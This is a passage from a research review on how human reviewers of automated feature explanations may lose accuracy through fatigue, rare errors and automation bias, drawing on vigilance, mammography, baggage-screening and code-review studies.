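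In *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (2021), McCarley and Yamani found evidence of a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses among 99 young adults. Later evidence has mostly been against a loss of sensitivity. When other researchers applied the same method to a large existing dataset, lapses better explained an apparent loss of sensitivity. In *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* (2026), McCarley, Gyles and colleagues tested 356 people and again found a stricter criterion and more lapses, but strong evidence against a loss of sensitivity. They traced an earlier apparent loss to a misspecified model. In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (2026), Skinner, Cook and colleagues also found that the criterion rose while sensitivity (d′) stayed the same.

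Klein and Feltmate think it would be wrong to rule out sensitivity loss in every task, and the recent studies cover only a few kinds of task. Still, a team planning a review should probably worry first about reluctance and lapses. It can check for lapses by planting easy errors, such as explanations borrowed from unrelated features, because a reviewer who starts to miss those has probably stopped reading.

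### Tasks that depend on meaning

Most of this evidence comes from experiments with lights, sounds and moving shapes. Gyles and colleagues reviewed the work on symbols and found very inconsistent results. In a 1984 experiment, people watched a series of digit pairs and looked for pairs whose digits differed by no more than one. Their detection rate fell over time. When the digits also had to add up to between 4 and 14, the detection rate rose instead, but other researchers failed to reproduce the rise.

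Gyles and colleagues suspect that many of these tasks don't suit signal detection theory. A person who can see two digits clearly knows whether they differ by one, so errors are probably slips or guesses. Judging an explanation is different, because explanations can fit the passages to varying degrees.

Their own experiment comes closer to this kind of judgement. It asked people to imagine they were monitoring a computer network for attacks. Every 1.5 seconds they saw a set of four three-digit numbers and had to judge whether it came from normal activity, which averaged below 500, or malicious activity, which averaged above 500. One set in five was malicious. As with the passages on a review page, no single number was enough to decide.

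Among the 180 people analysed, the hit rate fell by only about one percentage point between the first and last four minutes of a 12-minute session. In the model, lapses rose from about 5% of trials to 7%, but people also got better at estimating the average, which partly offset the lapses. This suggests that reviewers might become more skilled while their attention slips, and that a steady hit rate could hide both changes. However, 12 minutes is only long enough to review six explanations.

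In *Is Semantic Vigilance Impaired by Narrative Memory Demands?* (Epling, Edgar and colleagues, 2019), 35 participants picked out names of living things from a stream of 48 words a minute. The researchers expected detection to fall, as it had with the same task in *A new semantic vigilance task* (2016). Instead, hits stayed at around two-thirds for the full five minutes, and false alarms became rarer. Epling and colleagues suggest that learning may have hidden a decline, since every word was new. Every explanation is also new to a reviewer, at least in its details. But the task also tested eyesight, because the words appeared faintly over a pattern of circles, and five minutes may have been too short to show a decline.

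None of these experiments asked people to read one or more passages and decide whether a description was accurate. They make it risky to apply a figure from Mackworth's clock to reviewers, though they don't show that meaning protects people from the decline.

### What the theories predict for reviewers

Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, conclude that no single theory accounts for the decline. The main theories make different predictions about which pages a reviewer will get wrong, so a team could test them.

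The depleted-resources theory holds that attention draws on a limited supply, which the task uses up faster than the person can restore it. *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (Grier, Warm and colleagues, 2003) uses people's ratings of workload and stress to argue that monitoring is hard work, even when it looks dull. Fraulini and colleagues cite studies in which blood flow to the brain slowed as performance declined, and slowed more on tasks that required people to hold a standard in memory. If the theory is right, tired reviewers should do worst on the hardest pages, such as those with many weak passages that only partly fit. They should also miss more wrong explanations, flag more sound ones by mistake, and recover with rest. The recent evidence against a loss of sensitivity counts against this theory, at least for short tasks.

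Other researchers attribute the decline to mind wandering. They think the work demands too little, so people get bored and their thoughts drift. In Thomson's version, the capacity for attention stays constant, but people gradually lose control over where it goes. If this is right, a reviewer would be most likely to miss errors after a long run of plainly good explanations, and would miss obvious errors as well as subtle ones.

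The evidence that boredom causes the decline is mixed. People report more mind-wandering as a task goes on, and Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies in which more engaging tasks improved performance. But when Epling and colleagues gave people a story to follow during the word task, hits fell from 66% to 62%. If boredom were the problem, the story should have helped. In *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks* (2023), people had to hold back their usual response to a rare item. Their accuracy fell from 59% to 50% over four blocks when the task was demanding, but held steady when it was easy.

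People may report fewer targets over time because they learn how rare the targets are. In a 1978 analysis of 30 published studies, Craig found that observers tended to respond too often at first, then adjusted their responses to match the true number of targets. This would make their criterion stricter without any fatigue. A reviewer who expects half the explanations to be wrong would adjust only a little under the strict SPAR standard, which 38% failed, but a great deal when looking only for factual errors, which 4% contained. Rest wouldn't reverse the change, but telling reviewers the likely error rate beforehand should prevent much of it.

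**Strategic effort.** People may also keep weighing the value of the task against other things they could be doing, often without noticing. If so, the decline would depend on how much reviewers care about finding errors and whether they believe anyone will use their flags. Lupiáñez and colleagues cite two recent studies in which greater motivation and interest reduced both the decline in performance and the rise in distraction. Rewards may not be a lasting solution, since Hemmerich and colleagues report that they improved performance only briefly.

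Reviewers could save effort by reading less of each page, which the laboratory tasks did not allow. In the word task, each word vanished after a fifth of a second, whereas a review page stays on the screen and the reviewer decides how far down to read. Someone who begins to stop after the strongest passages will pass the buffer explanation every time, because the evidence against it, "Buffy", is further down. These errors would lower measured d′ even if the reviewer's judgement had not declined. The team could check by recording how far down each page reviewers scroll. It might then ask them to read to the end, although Mackworth's observers did no better when urged to pay attention.

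## Does the decline appear when reviewers set their own pace?

Mackworth's observers had only a moment to notice each double jump of the clock hand, so anyone whose mind wandered then missed it for good. Feature reviewers who stop concentrating for a minute can still return to the explanation and passages on the page. They lose the minute, but they miss a flaw only if they pass the explanation without going back to read it.

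Reviewers also choose how long to spend on each page and when to rest. They can slow down for a difficult feature, whereas an observer in the laboratory has to keep to the experimenter's pace. Their work is also less monotonous, because each explanation needs its own judgement. If the decline comes from boredom or from a pace that people can't sustain, it should be smaller for these reviewers.

The four reviewers can set their own pace, but they have to average two minutes per explanation, so one who spends six minutes on a difficult feature has to save four elsewhere. Experts who read screening mammograms can likewise take as long as they need over one woman's images, but they have a long list to get through, and nearly all of it is normal.

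### Mammography in England

In England, two expert readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. They work through batches of about 35 women, normally in the same order. If attention fell during a batch, both readers would be least attentive to the same women. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) tested a remedy in which the second reader went through the batch backwards. The randomised trial ran for a year at 46 screening centres, with 360 readers and 1,194,147 women.

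Having the two readers work in opposite orders didn't help. They found cancer in 0.88% of women when they worked in opposite orders and in 0.87% when they worked in the same order. They also disagreed about equally often (3.43% and 3.48% of cases), although the researchers had expected more disagreement if the two readers were at their best on different women. This result alone doesn't rule out a decline, since reversing the order might not help even if readers do get worse. But individual readers were also about as likely to find a cancer at the 40th case as at the first. Recalls did change, falling from 6.4% of women at the first position to 4.6% at the 40th.

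A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, and many experts go straight on to the next. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, therefore joined consecutive batches into longer sessions, which ended when an expert entered no decision for at least 20 minutes. They used the trial's records for 1,069,566 women and 360 experts, and added cancers found in the three years after screening to count missed cancers as well as detected ones. The analysis covers up to 200 cases in a row, or about two hours at the median pace of 36 seconds per case.

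The share of cancers the experts found didn't measurably change over those 200 cases. Recalls fell from 4.66% of women at the start to 3.69% at the 100th case and 3.24% at the 200th. The experts also sped up, from an average of 73.7 seconds per case to 60.6 and then 55.1. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the gap between the highest and lowest recall rates would mean 28,400 unnecessary recalls a year.

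Nobody randomised how long the experts worked, so the researchers checked for other explanations. Recalls fell whether experts read the list forwards or backwards. If women at the start of each list had looked more suspicious, recalls should have risen when experts read it backwards. The researchers also compared only sessions above a given length, in case the experts who chose long sessions were faster and recalled fewer women throughout, and the fall remained.

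Breaks partly reversed the change. Experts recalled about 5% of women when they resumed after a break of at least eight hours, and slightly fewer after shorter breaks. They seem to have returned more inclined to suspect cancer but no better at finding it. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that screening programmes should let experts choose how long to work and avoid interrupting them.

The result on cancers is consistent with no decline, but also with a modest one. The researchers estimate that every five additional cases multiplied the odds of finding a cancer by 0.998 (95% interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 cases, that compounds to a fall of about 8% in the odds, with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise.

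### A small loss in Norway

In *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) did find a modest decline. They analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists in Norway, who also set their own pace. A batch ended when the radiologist paused for at least 15 minutes. The table shows their estimates for three positions in a batch. The last two columns give d′ and c, calculated from these estimates.

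| Position in batch | Cancers flagged per 1,000 readings | Share of known cancers flagged | False positives | Median time | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 | 88.6% | 5.4% | 35 s | 2.8 | 0.20 |
| 60 | 3.9 | 87.7% | 4.9% | 27 s | 2.8 | 0.25 |
| 150 | 3.7 | 85.9% | 4.3% | 23 s | 2.8 | 0.32 |

Sensitivity (d′) barely changed while the criterion rose, so the radiologists apparently became more reluctant to flag a case but could still tell cancers from healthy tissue about as well as before. Backmann and colleagues estimate that the radiologists' greater speed accounted for only 17% of the effect of position on the odds of flagging a cancer.

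By position 200, the radiologists flagged 3.6 cancers per 1,000 readings, about 10% fewer than at position 10. The English estimate is close to this, at 8%, but the two studies reach different conclusions, mainly because the English estimate is too uncertain to count as a decline.

In the Norwegian study, radiologists flagged 7.2 cancers per 1,000 readings at the first three positions, nearly twice the rate beyond position 66. The researchers suspect that radiologists sometimes heard about suspicious cases from colleagues and read those first. The study's estimates exclude the first three positions, but if suspicious cases were also concentrated in the next few, detection would seem to fall because later positions contained fewer cancers. The study also counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist had flagged it, so it overstates the share of cancers flagged at every position.

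### Why a stricter criterion can cost little or a lot

When a reviewer's cut-off rises, the reviewer stops flagging items that fall between the old cut-off and the new one. The damage depends on how many of those items are targets. The table shows a reviewer with a d′ of 2 whose cut-off rises by 0.5 from three different starting points.

| Criterion | Hits per 100 wrong explanations | False alarms per 100 sound ones |
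|---|---|---|
| From −1 to −0.5 | 98 → 93 | 50 → 31 |
| From 0 to 0.5 | 84 → 69 | 16 → 7 |
| From 0.5 to 1 | 69 → 50 | 7 → 2 |

By becoming more reluctant to flag, a reviewer who starts out flagging on the slightest doubt loses 5 hits and avoids 19 false alarms, while one who is already reluctant loses 19 hits and avoids only 5 false alarms.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that different cut-offs for recall could reconcile the English and Norwegian results. English experts may start by recalling women on very slight signs, so that almost all the recalls they later drop are of healthy women. In Norway, more of the women near the cut-off may have cancer. The researchers point to detection rates of about 8.8 cancers per 1,000 women in England and 4.2 per 1,000 readings in Norway, but warn that the women's risks and the intervals between screenings also differ.

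There may not be much to reconcile, though. Suppose the evidence follows two equally wide normal curves, and an English expert starts by finding 81% of the cancers, the share that screening as a whole found. With the recorded drop in recalls, the expert would then miss about 7% of the cancers they had been finding, which is well within the study's margin of error. The loss would be smaller if most cancers were either obvious or invisible, because few would lie near the cut-off for recall.

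The same reasoning applies to explanations. A small rise in the criterion would hardly affect how often reviewers reject explanations borrowed from unrelated features, but it could be enough to make them accept the buffer explanation.

False alarms also do less harm in feature review than in mammography. A colleague can usually recheck one in a few minutes, whereas a false positive mammogram causes a healthy woman worry and further tests. A team that wants to find serious errors would therefore gain little from a stricter criterion, even one that raised the overall share of correct verdicts.

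### Baggage screening under time pressure

Airport security is a better guide to what happens when people have to hurry. European rules limit screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray images at a time. Many airports add fake weapons and bombs to the images of real bags and record whether the screener finds them. These fake threats are equivalent to seeded errors in feature review.

In a four-month field study (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023, *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*), 22 screeners were allowed to work for up to 60 minutes, while 19 others kept to about 20. The two groups found 85.5% and 85.7% of the fictional threats. Within the longer sessions, the hit rate held steady when images arrived slowly or at an average rate, but fell over time when they arrived quickly. The screeners also decided faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search as time went on.

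The long sessions averaged only 35 minutes, because screeners could stop when they felt tired and other duties ended many sessions early. The data for the last part of the hour therefore come partly from people who felt able to continue. Screeners said afterwards that it had become difficult to go on after an average of 39 minutes.

*Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) makes the 60-minute results more convincing. One group of professional screeners did a simulated version of their job for an hour without stopping, while another took a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes. Neither group's performance fell, though the breaks made the work less distressing.

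Even so, detection can decline when sessions are limited to 20 minutes. Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, analysed 642,035 fictional threats shown to 1,482 screeners at one airport. Within sessions of about 20 minutes, hit rates fell slightly, by about 0.3 percentage points for each standard deviation of time worked. They fell faster on busy days. A quiet room away from the passengers raised the hit rate by 1.14 percentage points but didn't slow the decline.

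A fast pace had a larger effect in an earlier field study that Buser and colleagues describe. When screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate dropped from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. The data from this study and the one by Latscha and colleagues can't separate a stricter criterion from a loss of sensitivity, because the airports' systems didn't record false alarms.

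A reviewer who spends two minutes on each explanation and reads 40 passages in that time has three seconds per passage, slightly less than the 3.6 seconds that screeners in the longer sessions spent on each bag. If a team raised its target from 3,000 reviews to 6,000 in the same 100 hours, its reviewers would have only 1.5 seconds per passage. The team might then see a real decline in hits, even though its reviewers could still pause whenever they liked.

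More complicated items may also tire people sooner. *FAST MRI* is a shortened breast scan that gives readers more images to look at than a mammogram does. In the training study *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)*, readers of larger batches tended to miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms, and their overall accuracy tended to worsen in batches of more than 50 scans. The researchers suggest that the extra images tired readers sooner. A review page with dozens of passages may be more like one of these scans than like a mammogram.

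### Evidence from reading code and text

Feature reviewers mostly read, whereas people who screen mammograms and baggage look at still images. The clearest evidence about an item's position in a reading task comes from code review, in which programmers check a colleague's proposed changes (a pull request) before adding them to a project. One pull request often covers several files, shown in sequence. Shape of Code's *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* (2022) reanalysed data from 219,476 pull requests in 138 projects and found that the number of comments fell by about 16% with each successive file. At that rate, the fifth file gets about half as many comments as the first.

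Reviewers might have good reasons to comment less on later files, such as having already pointed out a repeated mistake. A less likely explanation is that the most important files come first, since popular review tools sort files alphabetically, according to *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (2023). Comments are only a rough measure of detection, because a reviewer can read a file carefully and find nothing to say.

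The files in a pull request are perhaps more like the passages on one review page than like the explanations in a session, because they all bear on a single decision, which the reviewer can make before reaching the end. If attention to passages falls off in the same way, pages that put the strongest activations first would leave passages such as the one with "Buffy" until reviewers are reading least carefully. This could happen as easily on the first page of the day as on the last.

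People who judge text for search engines do something closer to feature review, because they read a document and decide whether it answers a query. Craswell (2022) describes large-scale labelling of this kind for Microsoft's Bing and reports that judgements varied with fatigue, time of day, day of the week and switches between tasks. Ordinary disagreement and anchoring on earlier information also affected the labels, so a team can't assume that every change over a shift comes from tiredness.

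Faster reading doesn't always make relevance judgements worse. In *The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior*, people had 15, 30 or 60 seconds to judge each document, and the limit didn't significantly affect the quality of their judgements. They did as well or better when they saw a paragraph-long excerpt, chosen by software for its relevance, instead of the full document. A reader can often recognise a document's subject from a few lines. It is harder to be sure that no passage contradicts an explanation without reading them all, so feature reviewers probably have less time to spare.

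Researchers preparing a systematic review, a survey of all the studies on a question, first screen thousands of abstracts to decide which studies to read in full. *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* (Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues, 2020) examined 329,332 of these decisions by 86 people and found an error rate of 10.76%, judged against the final list of included studies. In the randomised trial *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*, reviewers missed studies even though each had only 100 abstracts to screen. Both figures are averages over all the work, and there seems to be no study that tracks screeners' accuracy from the start of a session to the end. Still, they suggest that a team should expect a fair number of misses even from fresh reviewers.

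### What to expect from feature reviewers

No published study appears to track how feature reviewers' accuracy changes over a session. The three experts in *DECODE* took different amounts of time at different stages of the work, but those times don't show whether their verdicts became less accurate.

Judging from the other tasks, reviewers will most likely give faster verdicts and flag fewer explanations as a session goes on, without becoming much worse at telling good explanations from bad. Both mammography studies found this pattern, and the baggage studies are broadly consistent with it. If reviewers sped up as much as the English experts did, they would spend about 90 seconds on each explanation instead of two minutes.

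The loss of hits might be small. Between positions 10 and 200, the Norwegian radiologists' criterion rose by about 0.16. If a reviewer with a d′ of 2 started at a neutral criterion and it rose by the same amount, hits would fall from 84% to 80% and false alarms from 16% to 12%. Under the strict SPAR standard, by which 38% of explanations are wrong, the reviewer would flag about 38 explanations in 100 instead of 42.

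The loss could be larger for feature reviewers, because they lack some advantages that mammography experts have. English experts read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, and their programme audits their results. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite evidence that an expert can sometimes sense within a quarter of a second that an image is abnormal, which would help to explain why shorter searches did so little harm. A reviewer can't take in 40 passages of text at a glance, so one who spends 30 seconds less on a page has probably left some of them unread.

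The four reviewers could check part of this forecast from their own records if they read the explanations in random order. With 1,500 reviews in the earlier halves of their sessions and 1,500 in the later halves, a drop in flags from 42% to 38% would be just large enough to distinguish from chance. A rise in missed errors would be much harder to detect. If only factual errors count and 4% of explanations contain one, each half would include about 60 explanations with errors, and a fall in the hit rate from 84% to 80% would mean two or three extra misses.

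## What changes when wrong explanations are rare?

Even well-rested reviewers may become reluctant to flag explanations because so few of them are wrong. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Unlike the vigilance decrement, this effect depends on how often people expect a target, so a break shouldn't cure it.

In feature review, the prevalence of wrong explanations depends on what counts as wrong. It was 38% under the strict SPAR standard and 4% for factual errors alone, and it is presumably far lower for dangerous omissions.

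### Missing targets that are easy to see

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool in pictures made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. When half the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30% and took much less time to decide that a picture had no tool.

The same thing seems to happen to experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists. They spread the cases over nine months, so the share of mammograms with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer. These six missed 12% of the cancers, whereas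 all 14 together had missed 30% of the same cancers in the clinic.

The 15 cancers missed in the clinic were visible. In the laboratory, all six radiologists found seven of them, and at least one radiologist found each of the other eight.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient's care depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, which would have narrowed the difference in miss rates between the two settings. But people may also try harder when they know someone is checking. The clinic figure comes from a single reading of each case, so the true miss rate there could be from about 19% to 44%.

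### A stricter criterion and a shorter search

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, proposed that when targets are rare, people want more evidence before they call something a target (a stricter criterion) and give up sooner when they haven't found anything (a lower quitting threshold). In their experiments, both changed with prevalence, while sensitivity (d′) and the time people took to find a target did not.

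Either change could make a reviewer miss the fault in the buffer explanation. A reviewer with a stricter criterion reads the passage about "Buffy" and dismisses it as noise, while one with a lower quitting threshold approves the explanation before reaching that passage. Both approve the explanation, but the second reviewer spends less time on the page.

The mammography results hint that a stricter criterion wasn't the only cause there. The radiologists wrongly flagged 27% of the healthy cases in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic, a difference that could be due to chance. If nothing except their criterion had changed, the clinic figure would have been about 10% according to the standard formulas. Calculated d′ was lower in the clinic (about 1.4) than in the laboratory (about 1.8). Radiologists ending some searches early could explain this pattern, but so could other differences between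 the two settings, and 50 healthy cases are too few to be sure.

Some misses may be slips. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) argues that people who rarely see a target start to answer too quickly, and that they catch many of their mistakes if they can correct them. However, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) write in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* that slips have not explained the effect in general. Slips are also less likely when someone spends two minutes on each page, but an undo button would still be a simple precaution.

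### The 2026 meta-analysis

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Each compared a condition in which 1% to 30% of displays contained a target with one in which 40% to 60% did. On average, the criterion was much stricter when targets were rare (g = −1.80, 95% interval −2.14 to −1.46). Here g is the difference between the two conditions divided by the spread of people's scores, so the average shift was nearly twice that spread. Sensitivity didn't reliably change (g = 0.13, interval −0.11 to 0.37).

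The size of the shift varied widely across studies. Caruso and colleagues predict from this spread that a new study would find an effect between −3.50 and −0.10, which would be in the same direction but could be very small. The shift was larger when the two prevalences were further apart. Professionals and novices did not reliably differ.

The shift was 0.97 larger when people learned after every answer whether they were right than when they had no feedback, though the interval runs from 0.08 to 1.86. Summaries of their results at the end of each block of trials had no reliable effect, but all six estimates for them came from one publication.

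The average may be too high. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, and a test for this pattern was statistically significant (p = 0.013). This could happen if small studies with weak results were less likely to be published. Caruso and colleagues think differences in study design are a more likely cause, and that unpublished results wouldn't reverse the finding. They are probably right about the direction, but the average could still be an overestimate. They also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria.

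The meta-analysis therefore gives good evidence that people become stricter when targets are rare, but a team couldn't use its average to predict how many wrong explanations its reviewers will miss. Most of its low-prevalence conditions were also between 2% and 5%, and none were below 1%.

### When people widen the category instead

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students for whom the share stayed at 50% did not change their judgments.

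Levari and colleagues call this prevalence-induced concept change. It still happened when they warned students that blue dots would become rarer, and when they asked students to be consistent and offered money to the most consistent.

Their last experiment is the closest to feature review, because it used text and let people set their own pace. They asked 84 students to act as members of an ethics board and approve or reject 240 research proposals averaging 25 words. In one ambiguous proposal, researchers would give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it actually causes itching. The share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4% for half the students and stayed at a third for the rest. By the end, only the first group was rejecting more of the ambiguous proposals than at the start.

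Those shares are close to the 38% and 4% of explanations that fail the strict and factual SPAR standards. But the proposals had no objectively correct answers, so the experiment can show that the students' standard shifted but not that their judgement got worse.

Feedback seems to explain much of the conflict between the two effects. Lyu and colleagues repeated the dot task with 51 people and cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. People became less willing to call a dot blue when they were told after each answer whether they were right, and more willing when they got no feedback.

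The researchers suggest that feedback changes what people try to correct. With feedback, people notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they say "blue" less often. Without it, they notice only that they keep saying "not blue", so they may suspect they have become too strict and try to compensate by saying "blue" more often.

The widening is weaker in some other tasks. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals to pick out blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. As the share of blast cells fell from 50% to 20%, both groups became stricter about what they called a blast cell if they had feedback, though the professionals changed less. Neither group reliably changed without feedback.

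In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) had people search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in either 80% or 20% of displays. With feedback, people missed more targets when targets were rarer. In a second group of 98 people, who had no feedback, the miss rate did not reliably change, but people raised more false alarms.

### Which effect should apply to feature reviewers?

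The low-prevalence effect could still occur when reviewers seldom learn whether a verdict was right, because people can also become cautious when they already know that targets are rare. The radiologists in the clinic had no immediate feedback on the cancers they missed, but they knew that few women in a screening programme have cancer. The blood-cell professionals who started without feedback were also reluctant to report blast cells from the outset. Lyu and colleagues suspect that they brought this caution from work.

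Clear standards also matter, because concept change seems strongest when the boundary is vague, as with "blue" or "unethical", and people have no other information about how common the targets are. "Too broad" is a similarly vague standard, much less clear than "describes the wrong letters".

For imprecise explanations, then, concept change is the greater risk, but only if wrong explanations become rarer during the job. Reviewers who read the dictionary in random order would see a steady rate of about 38% and should show little of either effect. A team could create a drop by having reviewers read the explanations with the lowest automated scores first, or by training them on a batch full of errors and then giving them a random sample. In either case, reviewers might start to reject explanations they would have passed on the first day.

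The low-prevalence effect is more likely for dangerous errors. Most reviewers will assume that very few explanations hide anything dangerous, so they don't need feedback to become reluctant to flag one. This is a prediction from radiology, though. The experiments that compared feedback with no feedback used colours, shapes, cells and letters, and none asked people to check a description against passages they had read.

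A team could test which way its reviewers are drifting with two similar sets of borderline explanations. Half the reviewers would see one set early in the job and the other late, and the rest would see them in the opposite order. More flags on the later set would suggest that reviewers' idea of a wrong explanation has widened, and fewer would suggest that they have become more reluctant to flag. Both sets should appear at the same point in a working session, so that time on task doesn't distort the comparison.

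### A thousand reviews at two error rates

The table compares 1,000 reviews at 38% and 1% prevalence. The reviewer starts with a d′ of 2 and a neutral criterion. At 1%, the criterion stays the same or moves by 0.5 in either direction. The rates that Evans and colleagues report imply a shift of about 0.44 towards caution. Nobody has measured a comparable figure for concept change in reviewers, so the shift in the last row is only an illustration.

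| Wrong explanations in 1,000 | Reviewer's criterion | Misses | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 380 (38%) | Neutral (0) | 60 | 98 | 76% |
| 10 (1%) | Neutral (0) | 1.6 | 157 | 5% |
| 10 (1%) | Stricter (0.5), low-prevalence effect | 3.1 | 66 | 9% |
| 10 (1%) | Looser (−0.5), concept change | 0.7 | 305 | 3% |

Even if the reviewer doesn't change, flags become much less reliable at 1% prevalence, because almost all the explanations are sound. The low-prevalence effect nearly doubles the misses but removes more than half of the false alarms. With concept change, the reviewer catches about one more wrong explanation than the neutral reviewer but raises 148 more false alarms. Rechecking those would take a colleague about five hours at two minutes each.

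Whether a stricter criterion is a mistake depends on the cost of a miss. If a miss and a false alarm cost the same, the criterion that gives the lowest total cost is

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

where p is the prevalence. For this reviewer, it is about 0.24 at 38% prevalence and 2.3 at 1%. With a criterion of 2.3, the reviewer would find only one of the ten wrong explanations and flag almost no sound ones. That would still be slightly more accurate overall than passing everything, which is correct 99% of the time. Evans and colleagues make a similar point when they call the low-prevalence effect "probably adaptive" in most natural circumstances.

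At 1% prevalence, a neutral criterion is best only if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm leads to a two-minute recheck, a miss would have to be as bad as losing about 3.3 hours of work. Missing an explanation that mentions "so far" but leaves out "to date" probably isn't that harmful. If imprecise explanations ever became this rare, a team might reasonably let its reviewers flag only the ones they are confident about. At the present prevalence of 38%, the four reviewers would miss about 180 in their 3,000 reviews, and most of those misses would do little harm.

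Catching an explanation that hides a link to deception could easily be worth more than 3.3 hours. The team should therefore want reviewers to flag these errors on slight evidence, even though this means more rechecking. The team might also make errors seem more common, for example by planting some deliberately.

### Dangerous errors may be far rarer than 1%

If 100 of the million explanations hide something dangerous, as in the earlier illustration, their prevalence is 0.01%. The 1% rows would apply only if the team selected a batch in which dangerous errors were a hundred times more common than in the whole dictionary.

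With random sampling, the low-prevalence effect would make only a small difference. The four reviewers would have about a 22% chance of catching at least one dangerous error in their 3,000 reviews if they kept a neutral criterion, and about a 19% chance if the criterion rose to 0.5. In most cases they would fail because their sample contained no dangerous errors.

Extreme rarity might reduce detection by more than the table assumes. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied players of *Airport Scanner*, a phone game in which people search simulated X-rays of luggage for 78 kinds of banned item. Thirty of these appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found them only 27% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time.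 If the four reviewers also found only 27% of dangerous errors, their chance of catching at least one would fall to about 8%. This figure is probably pessimistic, because people playing a game may be less thorough than paid reviewers.

Mitroff thinks that players adjusted to how often each kind of item appeared, rather than to how often they saw banned items overall. If reviewers do the same, finding an imprecise explanation every five minutes or so won't keep them alert to dangerous ones. The team could have reviewers look for dangerous errors in a separate pass, without other errors to distract them, but they would then read many pages and find almost nothing.

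## How do a ready-made explanation and its score affect the reviewer's attention?

A feature reviewer sees a proposed explanation as soon as each page opens. The explanation is usually fluent and may come with a high automated score, so the reviewer may be inclined to agree with it before reading any passages. This can happen even when the reviewer is fully rested and expects many errors.

### Complacency, bias and fatigue

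Automation complacency means checking a system less because it is usually right. Automation bias means following its output even when other evidence points the other way. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research on both and concluded that they overlap and that attention plays a central part in each. Both affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias.

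Automation bias causes reviewers to make errors of omission, such as passing a faulty explanation because its high score gave no warning, and errors of commission, such as rejecting a sound explanation because its score was low.

Complacency arises when several tasks compete for a person's attention. Feature reviewers have only one task, which may protect them, although a reviewer with two minutes to read 40 passages also has to ration attention. The risk of complacency also depends on what counts as an error. Reviewers have little reason to become complacent about an explainer that fails 38% of the time, but much more reason if the measure is factual errors and these occur in only 4% of cases.

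Automation bias can affect a reviewer's judgment of the first item, before fatigue has had time to build up. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*, asked 214 university teachers to rate the same course paper beside a report from a fictitious AI detector. The report put the paper's AI content at either 7% or 87%. Teachers who saw the higher figure gave the paper lower marks for overall quality, originality, language and structure. Each teacher rated only one paper, so fatigue can't explain the difference.

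A team that looks only for a decline in hit rate over the session could miss this problem. If reviewers favour the explanation from the first page, their hit rate may be low throughout and hardly fall.

### What a suggested label does

The cleanest way to measure how a suggestion affects reviewers is to show it to some and not to others. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) did this with 410 annotators, who chose labels for excerpts from community conversations. In the main experiment, five annotators read each of 200 excerpts about health and vaccination. Without suggestions, a majority of the five chose 40% of the labels that OpenAI's GPT-4 had picked. When annotators saw GPT-4's labels, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them.

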